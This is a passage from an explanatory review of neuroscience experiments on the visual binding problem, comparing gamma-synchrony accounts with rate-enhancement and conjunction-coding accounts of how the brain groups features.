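$$C_{xy}(f) = \frac{|S_{xy}(f)|}{\sqrt{S_x(f)\,S_y(f)}}$$

S_x and S_y are the power (strength) of each signal at that frequency, averaged over many stretches of recording. S_xy is the average product of the two signals at that frequency, taking account of their phase difference. If the phase difference is the same in every stretch, the products add up and coherence approaches 1. If it varies at random, they cancel and coherence approaches 0. The averaging is essential because the formula gives exactly 1 for any two signals in a single stretch.

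Coherence is an awkward measure for testing binding by synchrony because it ignores the size of the phase difference. Two populations that always fire half a cycle apart can have a coherence of 1, even though under the hypothesis they represent different objects. Field potentials also pick up traces of spikes. Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, warn that this often contaminates the higher frequencies, so an increase in firing can look like an increase in gamma.

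### Bars, surfaces and rivalry

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from a study of anaesthetised cats that Charles Gray and colleagues published in 1989. They recorded from neurons in V1 whose receptive fields, the parts of the visual field to which they respond, lay in different places. Roelfsema reports that the neurons synchronised more strongly when one long bar of light crossed their receptive fields than when two separate short bars did. Singer (2021) reports in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* that neurons responding to continuous contours synchronised to within milliseconds even when up to 7 millimetres apart. On average, neither neuron in a pair led the other.

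Binding by synchrony predicts this result, but there is a simpler explanation. A long bar also stimulates all the neurons between the two recording sites, while two short bars leave a gap. If neurons synchronise mainly through their neighbours, the gap would disrupt synchrony between the sites regardless of how many objects the cat's brain represented.

Experiments with overlapping contours partly avoid this problem. Singer describes recordings in which a single moving contour made all the neurons it activated fire in synchrony. When two contours with different orientations overlapped and moved in different directions, the neurons split into two groups according to which contour they preferred. Neurons fired in synchrony with others in their group, but the two groups' firing was not correlated on a scale of milliseconds. All the neurons had raised their firing rates equally, so the rates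 did not reveal the division. The same neurons could therefore synchronise in one scene and not in another, which a fixed pattern of wiring would not by itself explain.

Castelo-Branco, Goebel and colleagues (2000), in *Neural synchrony correlates with surface segregation rules*, extended the test to surfaces. They used plaids, which consist of two overlapping striped patterns, or gratings, drifting in different directions. People see either two surfaces sliding over each other or one surface moving in an intermediate direction, depending on how bright the plaid is where the stripes cross. They recorded from two visual areas outside V1 in anaesthetised cats. According to Lima and colleagues' summary, neurons with similar preferred directions and overlapping or aligned receptive fields synchronised for both kinds of plaid. Neurons whose preferred directions differed by more than 20°, and whose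 receptive fields were not aligned, synchronised only for plaids that people see as one surface.

Lima and colleagues, who included Singer, then showed plaids to four awake monkeys and got a different result. A single grating produced strong gamma oscillations in V1, at 30 to 65 Hz. Adding the second grating sharply reduced the oscillations in the spikes, without a matching change in firing rates, and raised the frequency of the field potential by about 10%. These changes did not depend on whether the plaid should have looked like one surface or two, or on perceived grouping when one monkey had to attend to just one of the gratings. The researchers concluded that the binding needed to divide up a scene was unlikely to happen in V1. The cat result might still hold in later areas, but Thiele and Stoner (2003) had already studied one monkey that reported what it saw and found no consistent link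 between synchrony and perceived surfaces in MT, the motion area where one might expect it.

The third line of evidence concerns rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and perception switches between them. Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*, studied awake cats that had squinted since early in life and so perceived the signals from their two eyes in alternation. When the researchers showed a second image to the other eye, V1 neurons responding to the image that the cat still perceived became more synchronous and more regular in their rhythm. Synchrony therefore changed with perception, but the cats did not have to work out which features belonged together. The result fits equally well with the idea that synchrony helps a selected signal reach perception.

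### Singer's case for learned synchrony

In these recordings, neurons in visual cortex tend to synchronise when they respond to continuous contours, separate segments that lie on one line, contours with the same orientation, or contours that move together at the same speed. Singer argues that this pattern is not accidental. These relations are among the cues that Gestalt psychologists identified in the early twentieth century as making people see separate elements as a group. They also occur in natural scenes more often than chance would produce, because an object's edge is usually continuous and its parts usually move together. If learned connections store these regularities, as in the account described earlier, they would make neurons synchronise in line with the Gestalt rules.

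Surgery gave direct evidence that connections within the cortex cause the synchrony. The left half of the visual field activates the right hemisphere and the right half activates the left, so a contour that crosses the middle activates both. Neurons in the two hemispheres synchronised for such contours until experimenters cut the fibres joining the hemispheres. Before the cut, the two sides fired with no lag, even though signals take time to cross. Two-way connections can therefore cancel out a delay, and Singer says simulations have confirmed this.

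This evidence better supports the claim about how synchrony arises than the claim about what it does. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* (2024) starts from much the same idea about learning but concludes that synchrony indicates how familiar or probable a stimulus is. A smooth contour would then synchronise neurons because such contours are common, and the brain would not need to use the synchrony to assign the contour's parts to an object.

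Singer also replies to two criticisms. One is that gamma oscillations are too unstable to serve as a tag. Singer answers that critics have confused synchrony with sustained oscillation. In awake animals, he argues, neurons synchronise in short bouts at irregular intervals, and any oscillation lasts only a few cycles. This weakens objections to gamma, but it makes it harder to explain how synchrony could tag several objects at once. Each object has its own slot in a regular cycle, but irregular bouts for two objects could overlap unless something kept them apart.

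The other criticism is that synchrony in V1 does not include all the neurons that respond to an object. Singer replies that V1 performs only basic grouping and that grouping into whole objects happens in later areas, where neurons already respond to more complex combinations of features. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for whole-object grouping must come from those later areas, and much of the original evidence came from V1.

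### How far and how fast

Roelfsema's first objection is that gamma synchrony between neurons falls to zero when they are more than a few millimetres apart, while the head and legs of a giraffe in a picture can activate parts of human V1 that are centimetres apart. *Collinear Stimuli Induce Local and Cross-Areal Coherence in the Visual Cortex* (Gilad, Meirovithz and colleagues, 2012) reports that in monkeys, two small patterns only 0.75° apart near the centre of gaze activated parts of V1 about 6 millimetres apart. At that magnification the full moon, half a degree wide, would cover about 4 millimetres, so gamma synchrony could hardly reach from one side of it to the other. Singer's figure of 7 millimetres extends the range, but it is still too short for larger objects.

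Slower rhythms synchronise over longer distances. Gilad and colleagues stained the visual cortex of two monkeys with a dye whose fluorescence changes with voltage, and compared responses to patterns arranged along a line with responses to patterns at right angles to their neighbours. The aligned patterns produced more coherence at 7 to 14 Hz, the alpha band, both within V1 and between V1 and V2, the next visual area. The difference remained after the researchers subtracted the average response to each stimulus. Gamma power was no higher than when the monkeys looked at only a fixation point.

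These results only weakly support a timing tag. The main measurements covered only the first 100 milliseconds after the patterns appeared, about one alpha cycle, so a burst of activity at the onset could look like a rhythm. Subtracting the average response would not remove a burst that was larger or earlier on some trials. Roelfsema adds that some people have no measurable alpha peak in their brain rhythms, and that alpha activity falls when an image appears or a person attends to it, which is when binding would be needed.

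The other problem is the delay between visual areas. Jia and colleagues recorded spikes in V1 and in the layer of V2 that receives input from V1. Roelfsema reports that the two sets of neurons synchronised only weakly, and only if their receptive fields overlapped. The V2 spikes came about 3 milliseconds after those in V1, which at 40 Hz is a phase difference of 43°. Four such delays would add up to 12 milliseconds, or almost half a cycle. If V1 neurons responded to a red square and a blue circle half a cycle apart, neurons four stages later would respond to the square at about the same time as V1 neurons responded to the circle.

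The delay matters when an object's features are represented in areas at different distances from V1, or when signals reach an area by routes of different lengths. Neurons that compare signals within a single area are otherwise unaffected, because the whole pattern arrives equally late. The recordings between hemispheres show that two-way connections can remove a lag, but the V2 recordings show that they don't always. V2's input layer may be an unfavourable place to look for synchrony without a lag, because a lag is most likely where signals first arrive.

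### Images with and without gamma

Gratings and red surfaces produce much stronger gamma in people and monkeys than many other images do. Roelfsema argues that if gamma mattered for perception, gratings and red objects should have some special status in what people see, but knows of no evidence that they do. *Surface color and predictability determine contextual modulation of V1 firing* reports that surfaces of every hue produced strong gamma in V1 compared with colourless ones, so red is not unusual in this respect.

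When the same study changed the colour of only the part of a surface that covered a neuron's receptive field, firing was high but gamma dropped sharply. Small breaks in a regular stimulus can have a similar effect, as Foster and Bartoli (2022) describe in *Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations*. In *Superimposed gratings induce diverse response patterns of gamma oscillations*, gamma grows with the size and contrast of a grating and falls when a second grating crosses it at right angles. One explanation is that gamma reflects how well a neuron's input can be predicted from its surroundings. *More Gamma More Predictions* applies this to movement. Regular motion, including some motion in natural films, produces gamma, while irregular motion disrupts it. Eye movements are unlikely to explain such differences, because responses to gratings and noisy images also differ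 in anaesthetised, paralysed cats (*Broadband synergy versus oscillatory redundancy in the visual cortex*, 2026).

Gamma is strong for large uniform surfaces and regular stripes, which are easy to group, and tends to be weaker for cluttered scenes with broken contours and irregular textures, which are harder to group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if gamma synchrony served binding. Besosa and colleagues likewise found in their review of the evidence that gamma synchrony is often weak, intermittent or absent in awake animals under natural conditions, and that it appears weaker and less consistent in humans than in cats and some other primates.

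*Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (2026) argues in reply that the dependence of gamma on the stimulus would help to separate a textured figure from its background. Neighbouring populations that respond to similar textures have similar gamma frequencies, so they can lock together, while populations that respond to different textures cannot. This directly applies the locking condition in the Kuramoto model, and it is plausible for adjoining patches of texture. But it does not solve the earlier problem of objects whose parts differ in contrast, or explain how parts that are far apart are grouped.

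### Two items in memory

Siegel and colleagues looked for separate time slots directly. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while monkeys held two items in memory before responding. They then used a decoder, a program that infers the items from neural activity, and compared its accuracy at different phases of the gamma cycle. According to Roelfsema, decoding was about 7% better at the best phase than at the worst. The best phases for the two items differed by about 5 milliseconds, as they might if each item had its own slot.

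However, decoding of both items stayed above 90% of its maximum at every phase. If the items were represented at separate phases, a decoder restricted to one item's phases should have found little information about the other. Errors in estimating the phase would blur the boundary between the two sets of phases, so the true difference may be larger than 7%. Even so, a neuron receiving this activity would gain very little by responding at only one phase, and it would still receive information about both items. The result suggests that timing slightly modulates the memory signals but does not separate them.

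### Coherence as cause or consequence

Studies of attention have often found more gamma coherence between visual areas when an animal attends to a stimulus. According to the communication-through-coherence hypothesis, the matching rhythms let the signal through, but the signal could also produce the coherence. Marius Schneider, a neuroscientist in Frankfurt, explained how in a 2021 talk whose abstract appears on World Wide's *local oscillations* page. Spikes from a sending area cause input currents both in that area and in the receiving area. Since field potentials mainly reflect input currents, recordings from both areas contain the same rhythm and are coherent even if the receiving neurons have no rhythm of their own. The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) describes how Schneider and Martin Vinck put the idea into equations and tested it against recordings.

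For example, suppose the receiving area's signal consists of the sender's rhythm at half its amplitude, plus unrelated noise with the same power as the sender's rhythm. Coherence is then 0.5 / √(0.25 + 1), or about 0.45. If the sender's rhythm doubles in amplitude and nothing else changes, coherence rises to 1 / √(1 + 1), or about 0.71, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the areas had become better synchronised.

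Several models suggest that coherence between brain areas may not be what causes them to communicate. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* (2024) shows that one area driving another is enough to produce high phase coherence. In the model from *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* (Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck, 2023), coherence depended largely on the sender's gamma frequency, which attention is known to shift. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) attributes both coherence and effective communication between V1 and V2 to normalisation, in which neurons scale their responses by the activity around them. If so, coherence would neither cause communication nor result from it.

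Phase could still affect the receiving neurons, and *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal* (Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter, 2025) found that it does. Two macaques watched a shape that kept changing and had to release a lever when its original form returned. At random moments, the researchers sent a weak electrical pulse into V2, which caused a brief volley of spikes, and recorded the response in V4. The V4 neurons responded 10 to 15 milliseconds later, but only if the volley arrived during a window lasting about a quarter of their gamma cycle.

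The monkeys' behaviour also depended on the phase at which the spikes arrived. In sessions where the pulses increased misses, the animals missed 31.9% of targets at the most disruptive phase, 15% at the least disruptive and 12.5% without a pulse. At the disruptive phase, correct responses came 45 milliseconds later in one monkey and 70 milliseconds later in the other. The effect was similar when the stimulated part of V2 was processing a shape the monkey was supposed to ignore, which suggests that the effect depended on V4's rhythm rather than V2's.

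This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters triggered the spikes themselves. It shows that the phase of V4's rhythm controls how much a sudden volley affects V4. It does not show that areas produce the coherence seen in ordinary recordings by adjusting their phases to each other, so Schneider's explanation could still account for most of that coherence. An artificial volley is also more synchronous than most natural input. The monkeys had to select one shape and ignore others, so the experiment bears on attention rather than binding.

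### Recording without a grouping task

In experiments on anaesthetised cats, or on monkeys that only have to watch a fixation point, the researchers decide from the picture which parts belong together. The cat cannot report whether it sees one bar or two, and the monkey does not need to group anything else on the screen. Replacing two short bars with one long one changes the number of objects, but it also changes which neurons respond, how strongly they respond and how predictable their surroundings are, and any of these can alter synchrony.

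A better test keeps the picture the same and compares trials in which the animal groups the picture's parts differently, or compares pairs of points that differ only in whether they belong to the same object. The animal's behaviour must also show that it has worked out the grouping, as it does when monkeys trace one of two curves with their attention. Negative results must meet the same requirement, because gamma that is absent while a monkey stares at a dot might still appear when the monkey has to decide which contours belong together.

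## Experiments with grouping tasks and interventions on the cortex

Curve tracing comes close to providing the test that earlier recordings lacked. The animal has to work out which contours belong together, and its eye movement shows whether it was right. In 2004, Roelfsema, Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse measured synchrony in monkeys performing this task. Other researchers have used light to add spikes in the cortex or to silence neurons partway through their response.

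### Tracing a curve

The monkey looks at a small red point on a screen that also shows two curves, a target and a distractor. Only the target curve is connected to the point. While keeping its eyes on the point, the monkey has to follow the target curve mentally to a larger red circle at the far end. It then has to look at that circle. To do this, it has to group the pieces of the target curve and keep them apart from the distractor.

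Meanwhile, electrodes record from V1 neurons whose receptive fields lie at different places on the curves. In Roelfsema's example, sites 1 and 2 are on the target and site 3 is on the distractor. Binding by synchrony predicts that the neurons at sites 1 and 2 will synchronise more strongly with each other than with those at site 3.

Synchrony was about equally strong for neurons on the same curve and neurons on different curves, both in this example and on average. The peaks in the cross-correlograms were about 100 milliseconds wide, or four gamma cycles, so none of this was gamma synchrony. Peaks that wide are far too broad to separate two groups that fire 12.5 milliseconds apart. The correlation coefficients were around 0.01, and in one of the three monkeys the neurons did not synchronise at all.

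Even a correlation of 0.01 can matter when a downstream neuron pools many inputs, because weak correlations add up. If *n* equally variable inputs all have a correlation of *c* with one another, the variance of their sum is 1 + (*n* − 1)*c* times what it would be for independent inputs. For a thousand inputs and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about eleven times as large. The weak synchrony is therefore less damaging to the hypothesis than the finding that synchrony was the same within and between curves, because such a signal cannot separate the curves however many neurons carry it. The researchers could even create stimuli for which grouping reduced synchrony.

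In the same task, V1 neurons fire faster when their receptive fields lie on the target curve than on the distractor, so information about the grouping does reach V1 and appears in the firing rates. Singer's defence, that V1 does only basic grouping and later areas handle whole objects, is therefore weak here. Later areas might still use synchrony to work out the grouping and then send the result to V1 as a change in rate, but then synchrony would not tag the contours.

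The plaid experiment by Thiele and Stoner (2003) also went against the hypothesis. Synchrony between MT neurons did not increase when the two gratings looked like one moving surface, although the neurons' direction preferences, measured from their firing rates, did change with how the plaids looked. MT is a better place than V1 to look for the binding of motion signals, so this result is harder to attribute to searching in the wrong area. It conflicts with earlier results from anaesthetised cats, but the experiments differed in species, brain area and anaesthesia, so it is difficult to say why.

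### The same spikes in a burst or spread out

These recordings show when synchrony occurs but not whether the rest of the brain responds to it. Mark Histed and John Maunsell (2014) tested this in mice with optogenetics, a technique that modifies chosen neurons so that light can switch them on or off. They trained the mice to report when light had activated neurons in V1. They used strong pulses of 3 milliseconds, which produced a sharp burst of spikes, and weak pulses of 100 milliseconds, which produced a small rise in firing that lasted until the light went off.

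The number of extra spikes depended on the total light energy and hardly at all on how long the pulse lasted. The researchers could therefore evoke the same number of extra spikes either almost at once or spread over 100 milliseconds. The mice detected both equally well, and pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference. Roelfsema concludes that the areas that receive V1's output can add up spikes over up to 100 milliseconds, and that synchrony does not make those spikes more effective.

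Whether synchrony helps should depend on the state of the receiving neuron. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold. If the voltage is far below it, a single spike has no visible effect and several have to arrive together. If the voltage is already close to the threshold, or fluctuates a lot on its own, isolated spikes will often be enough. Roelfsema accepts that this may differ between brain regions, so the result in mice does not rule out coincidence detection in every region.

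Light also activates the cortex differently from an image. An image activates neurons according to their preferred features, in an order set by the pathways from the eye, while light activates whichever light-sensitive neurons it reaches. Mice are not used to these patterns of activity, but training can improve their ability to detect them tenfold or more, as V1 comes to respond more strongly to the same light. A trained mouse may therefore have learned to use V1 activity in a way that it would not for ordinary vision. Steady light can also set off a gamma rhythm much like the one a lasting image produces, so a long, even pulse does not guarantee evenly spread spikes.

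The task limits what the experiment can show about binding. The mice had to report whether anything had happened, and the total number of spikes is enough for that. Binding by synchrony depends on which neurons fire together. A mouse could be very good at telling which neurons do so and still detect a burst no better than a drawn-out response. A more direct test would activate two groups of neurons, keep the number of spikes constant, and reward the mouse for distinguishing trials in which the groups fire together from trials in which they alternate.

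The mouse result counts strongly against the claim that synchronous spikes generally have more influence on later stages. Proponents usually cite this claim to argue that the brain could read the tag. Timing did matter in the experiment by Drebitz and colleagues, where a volley of spikes affected V4 only when it arrived in the right part of the gamma cycle. Their monkeys had to select one of several competing shapes, while the mice had nothing to ignore. Timing may matter more when inputs compete, which would fit its proposed role in attention better than a general role in binding.

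### Binding by rate enhancement

Roelfsema proposes instead that the brain binds the features of an object by making all the neurons that code for them fire faster. The firing rate then conveys two things at different times. When an image appears, a wave of activity travels from lower to higher visual areas in roughly 100 milliseconds. During this wave, a neuron's rate shows how well the stimulus matches the feature it codes for. Afterwards, signals returning from higher areas and spreading sideways within each area raise the rates of the neurons that code for one of the objects, while neurons that code for other objects and the background keep firing at their earlier rate.

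The first wave also includes any conjunction units the brain already has, which Roelfsema calls base groupings. The later process, incremental grouping, handles combinations without a dedicated unit, such as the outline of a particular zebra. Psychologists would describe this process as attention spreading over an object. The hypothesis is close to Treisman's feature integration theory, except that attention selects an object rather than a place. This difference matters when two objects overlap, because people can attend to one even though both occupy the same part of the visual field.

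In a curve-tracing task, Arezoo Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema found that V1 neurons near the start of the target curve began to fire faster than those on the distractor about 113 milliseconds after the curves appeared. For neurons near the end of the curve, the difference began at about 240 milliseconds. The extra activity therefore moved along the curve, as expected if the brain works out step by step which contours are connected. It also follows other cues that lead people to group elements, such as similar colour and smooth continuation.

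Neurons in V1, V4 and the frontal eye fields, which help plan eye movements, all fire faster for the target curve, and the difference arises almost simultaneously in the three areas. In a search task, where the animal has to remember the target's shape, the increase comes earlier in the frontal eye fields than in V4. One would expect this timing if the signal starts wherever the brain has the relevant information. Tirin Moore and Katherine Armstrong tested the connection between these two areas by electrically stimulating the frontal eye fields. V4 neurons that responded to the corresponding object then fired more, so a signal in one area can cause the increase in another.

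A second line of evidence is figure–ground modulation, the tendency of neurons to fire faster for a figure than for its background even when the part of the image inside their receptive fields is the same. When a screen is full of short lines that slope to the left, except in a square area where they slope to the right, people see a square. V1 neurons with receptive fields anywhere inside the square fire faster, and the increase stops abruptly at its edge. For a U-shaped figure, the increase covers both legs but not the gap between them. Foreground objects in natural images also produce this effect.

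### Silencing the late response

Faster firing could be a by-product of seeing a figure, so Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, tested whether mice need the late part of the V1 response, when figure–ground modulation appears. In one kind of task, the mice had to detect a striped patch on a plain grey background, and in the other, a figure that differed from a textured background. The researchers used light to silence V1 at different delays after the image appeared.

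When Kirchberger and colleagues silenced the whole V1 response, the mice did badly at both tasks, as if they were largely blind. When the silencing began just after the first wave of activity had passed through V1, the mice could still detect the patch on grey but not the figure on the texture. *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice* describes the usual explanation, which is that interactions within V1 strengthen the response to the figure's edges, and then feedback from higher areas fills in the rest of the figure. Consistent with this, Kirchberger and colleagues also found that silencing higher visual areas weakened figure–ground modulation in V1.

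They also traced part of the circuit, which includes two kinds of inhibitory neuron. Somatostatin cells inhibit the pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and VIP cells inhibit the somatostatin cells. Figures made the VIP cells more active and the somatostatin cells less active than backgrounds did, which reduced the inhibition of the pyramidal neurons. Silencing the VIP cells reduced the modulation, so this release from inhibition is one of its causes.

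The experiment shows that mice need late activity in V1 to find a figure on a textured background. It does not show that they use the higher firing rate, because silencing neurons also removes the timing of their spikes, including any synchrony that might have developed late in the response and signaled the grouping. The case for rates over timing depends on both this result and the recordings, in which late firing rates differ between figure and background while synchrony does not reliably follow the grouping.

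Results from mice also may not carry over to primates. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* tested humans, macaques, mouse lemurs and mice on figures that moved in the opposite direction to their background. The primates used the motion to find the figure whatever its texture. Mice depended heavily on the texture and resorted to memorising the patterns when these were naturalistic. Their V1 activity did not support finding the figure from motion alone. This does not undermine Kirchberger and colleagues' result, because their mice could use other differences between figure and background, such as the orientation of the stripes. But late V1 activity might contribute something different in an animal that groups by motion more easily.

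### How long grouping takes in people

People take longer to group parts of an object that are farther apart, as expected if the extra activity has to spread across the object. The time to trace a curve increases with its length, and also when a distracting curve runs close by. Roelfsema suggests that the activity spreads in several visual areas at once. Neurons in higher areas have large receptive fields, so each step there covers a long stretch of curve. When another curve is close, those receptive fields include both curves, so the brain has to rely on areas with finer resolution, where each step is shorter.

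Danique Jeurissen and colleagues tested this idea by showing people line drawings with two marked points and asking whether the points lay on the same object. They modified some of the drawings to make the shapes hard to recognise. They then calculated the smallest number of circles that would connect the points while staying inside the object. Narrow parts need more circles than wide parts because the circles have to be smaller. If each circle is one step of the spreading activity, reaction time should increase in proportion to the number of circles.

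The correlation between the predicted and actual reaction times across pictures was 0.76, so the model accounts for about 58% of the variation. Its predictions were less accurate for recognisable objects. Roelfsema suggests that this is because neurons that recognise an animal can send feedback directly to its head, legs and tail, without waiting for activity to spread through the body. This is plausible, but it means that the model works best for the shapes least familiar to people.

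In another experiment, Roos Houtkamp and Roelfsema gave people several curves to trace and found that people grouped only one curve at a time. Roelfsema treats this as evidence against synchrony, because synchrony should allow several groups at once. He also cites experiments in which people respond to two stimuli in quick succession. The early sensory processing of the second stimulus can overlap with that of the first, but choosing the second response has to wait.

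These results are better evidence about how the brain carries out grouping than about which neural code it uses. Nobody recorded neurons in the reaction-time experiments, and synchrony could also spread from neighbour to neighbour along a curve and take longer to reach distant parts. A brain with two or three time slots might still fill them one after another. The delay between two responses could also arise in planning movements, after the brain has bound the features of both stimuli. The reaction times do rule out one attractive version of binding by synchrony, in which every object in a scene acquires its own tag at once and without effort. The rate-code theory, by contrast, requires the brain to group objects one at a time.

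### Problems for a rate code

A high firing rate is ambiguous because grouping and higher contrast both raise it. Suppose a V1 neuron fires 20 times a second for a faint contour and 40 times for a strong one, and grouping raises either rate by a quarter. It then fires 25 times a second for a faint contour in the selected object and 40 for a strong contour in the background. Selecting the contour with the highest rate would therefore give the wrong one.

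Roelfsema answers that grouping affects some neurons much more than others. Suppose a second neuron responds to the same contour but is unaffected by grouping. The two neurons fire 25 and 20 times a second for the faint contour, a ratio of 1.25, and 40 and 40 times for the strong one, a ratio of 1. A later area that compared the two neurons could therefore identify the selected contour at any contrast. Recordings from V1 during curve tracing support this, because researchers can decode from the same population of neurons both the contrast of a curve and whether the monkey is attending to it. The recordings cannot show that later areas make the comparison. If they do, the tag has its own channel, as Shadlen and Movshon required, but the channel is a difference between neurons' responses instead of the timing of spikes.

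The other main limitation is that the theory allows only one group at a time. In principle a brain could use a different firing rate for each object, but Roelfsema thinks it is hard to see how a later area could pick out the group with the second-highest rate. With two objects, one group may be enough, because if the neurons for red and square fire faster, blue and circle must belong to the other object. If a green triangle is also in view, the remaining colours and shapes could pair up in two ways, and the brain has to select a second object to find out which is right.

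Processing objects one at a time helps when they share a feature. A red square and a red triangle were a problem for synchrony because the neuron for red needed two phases at once. With rate enhancement, the neurons for red and square fire faster first, and those for red and triangle fire faster later. But the later stage then needs a memory of the first pair after the enhancement has moved on, and the theory does not include a mechanism for this. Processing objects in turn is also slow. Roelfsema estimates that incremental grouping takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, or four to twelve gamma cycles, each time the eyes come to rest. That is fast enough for viewing a scene object by object, but a sentence with several people in several roles would also need a good deal of memory.

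An account based on rate enhancement must also explain what assigns the tag. The extra activity has to spread to the right neurons, and for the crossing arrows the nearest smooth continuation would again lead it into the wrong object. Roelfsema says it is not yet clear which patterns of connections keep the spread within one object. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* addresses this problem with a model network that learns to group through a spreading process at several scales. Such a model can show that learning can produce suitable connections, but not that the brain has them.

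Most of the evidence for the theory comes from Roelfsema's laboratory, and much of it from tasks that require attention to one object. Those tasks make it difficult to separate the claim that faster firing binds features from the more widely accepted claim that neurons fire faster for whatever an animal attends to. Roelfsema regards the two as the same process. Someone who thinks binding can happen without attention would want to see an object's features bound while the neurons that code for them do not fire faster.

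### A texture experiment in favour of synchrony

The strongest recent case for synchrony comes from an experiment on people by Maryam Karimian, Mark Roberts and colleagues, *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (2026). If people group textures according to the Kuramoto model's locking condition, they should do worse when the contrasts inside a figure vary more, because the frequencies then differ more, and when its elements are farther apart, because the coupling is then weaker.

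Eight observers viewed a screen of small striped rings of different contrasts. In one quarter of the screen, the rings inside a rectangle varied less in contrast than those outside it, though the average contrast was the same. The observers kept their eyes on a central point and reported whether the rectangle was upright or lying on its side. The researchers combined five levels of variation inside the rectangle with five levels of spacing between the rings, for 25 conditions. Each observer completed 6,750 trials, 750 in each of nine daily sessions. In the last session, the rectangle moved to the opposite quarter of the screen.

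Both predictions held. Increasing the variation in contrast by one standard deviation reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 44%, and the same increase in spacing reduced them by about 23%. For someone who is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), the first change would lower accuracy to about 63% and the second to about 70%.

The researchers then built a model of V1 from coupled oscillators. The contrast inside an oscillator's receptive field sets its frequency, and the coupling between two oscillators falls off exponentially with the distance between them on the cortex. The strength of the coupling and its rate of decline came from recordings in monkeys, so the researchers did not adjust them to fit the observers' answers. They showed the model the same textures and measured how closely its oscillators aligned:

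$$R = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_j}\right|$$

If each of the *N* phases θ_j is drawn as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its angle, *R* is the length of the average arrow. *R* equals 1 when all the phases match and is close to 0 when they are spread evenly around the cycle.

When the model's synchrony rose by one standard deviation, the observers' odds of answering correctly rose by a factor of 2.19 (95% interval 1.38 to 3.33). That would take someone from 75% correct to about 87%. The researchers also let the couplings strengthen between sessions when oscillators had been in step on trials likely to be correct. They set the learning parameters using the first two sessions of seven observers and predicted the remaining training sessions of the eighth, repeating this for each observer in turn. The growth in the model's synchrony predicted how the observers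 improved.

The experiment used a model of gamma to predict behaviour but did not measure gamma in the observers, so it cannot show that their neurons synchronised or that synchrony helped them to see the rectangle. Other mechanisms would also predict the two main trends. The background always had the maximum variation in contrast, so when the rectangle's variation was also at its highest level, it was no different from its surroundings and could not be found by any method. Wider spacing leaves fewer rings inside the rectangle. If the distance between rings grows by half, only about 44% as many fit into the same area, so any mechanism that estimates how much the contrast varies has fewer examples to use.

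The researchers also compared synchrony with firing rates in their model. The average rate inside the rectangle barely predicted accuracy. The difference in rate between the rectangle and the background predicted it better, though less strongly than synchrony did. Each standard deviation in that difference changed the odds of a correct response by a factor of 0.58 (equivalent to 1.72 in the other direction). But the model uses an oscillator's frequency as its firing rate and has no feedback from higher areas, so it lacks the late increase in firing that binding by rate enhancement depends on. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the two theories.

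The experiment shows that stimulus-dependent gamma is compatible with one kind of grouping, the separation of a fairly uniform patch from a varied background. This weakens the argument that gamma cannot help with grouping because it changes with contrast. The result does not extend to the link between a colour and a direction of motion. Recording from observers' brains during the task would be a first step, and changing the gamma frequency in part of the cortex without changing the picture would be a stronger test.

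### Are features separate enough to need binding?

All of these experiments assume that the brain has to put features together. Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue in *Beyond binding* that this problem may be an artefact of how neuroscientists have described the visual cortex. On the traditional view, MT handles motion and V4 handles colour, so the brain must later combine their results. They argue that experimenters found specialised areas partly because they tested one feature at a time. In ferrets, when researchers varied orientation, length, direction and speed together, different combinations of these features activated the same groups of neurons.

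They also draw on a study of more than 300 people who had had strokes. Both were among the researchers, who tested eight abilities, including the perception of colour, shape, texture and motion, and looked for links with the location of the damage. They found the expected link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in the visual field, but no consistent link between colour perception and V4 or between motion perception and MT. Famous patients who seemed to have a single deficit also had others. For example, L.M., known for being unable to see motion, also had trouble with some shapes that didn't involve motion.

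Scholte and de Haan propose instead that visual neurons respond jointly to features that go together in nature. On this view, illusory conjunctions need another explanation. They think these errors occur because experiments show people arbitrary combinations of features very briefly, which removes the regularities that vision normally relies on.

Their proposal in effect argues for conjunction units, but only for the conjunctions that an animal is likely to meet. This explains why a brain would not need billions of them, but it explains less well how people see at once that a familiar shape has an unfamiliar colour. Neurons can also respond to several features without their activity showing which features belong together. If a population adds up its responses to colour and shape, an experimenter can read both from the same neurons, but not which colour goes with which shape. To preserve the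 pairing, the population has to respond to the combination in a way that the separate features don't predict.

Roelfsema and Thomas Serre replied in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026). According to Scholte and de Haan's summary, they hold that the brain generally has to bind features across separate maps to perceive objects coherently. Scholte and de Haan answer in *Beyond binding* (2026) that the cortex is specialised but not segregated. For example, parts of V4 respond especially strongly to colour but also carry information about shape and position, and MT is strongly tuned to motion but also codes for depth. Scholte and de Haan predict that if researchers sample the cortex densely with natural images, the information about each feature will change gradually from place to place, with no sharp borders.

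Some evidence on the human brain fits this. A talk abstract in *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, the programme of a 2026 Vision Sciences Society symposium, reports that brain scans carried information about both colour and form in every region tested along the object-recognition pathway except one colour-sensitive region in front of V4. Each point in such a scan averages over many neurons, so it could still contain separate cells for colour and form.

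Scholte and de Haan disagree with Roelfsema less than their papers' titles suggest. They agree that the brain needs attention, grouping and feedback when objects hide one another, when a scene is cluttered or when a task asks about a relation, such as whose hand is in the picture. Roelfsema accepts that base groupings are enough for many simple scenes. The two sides differ over how often the brain needs more than base groupings. Neither thinks that synchrony provides it, and Scholte and de Haan write that the evidence has largely refuted that mechanism.

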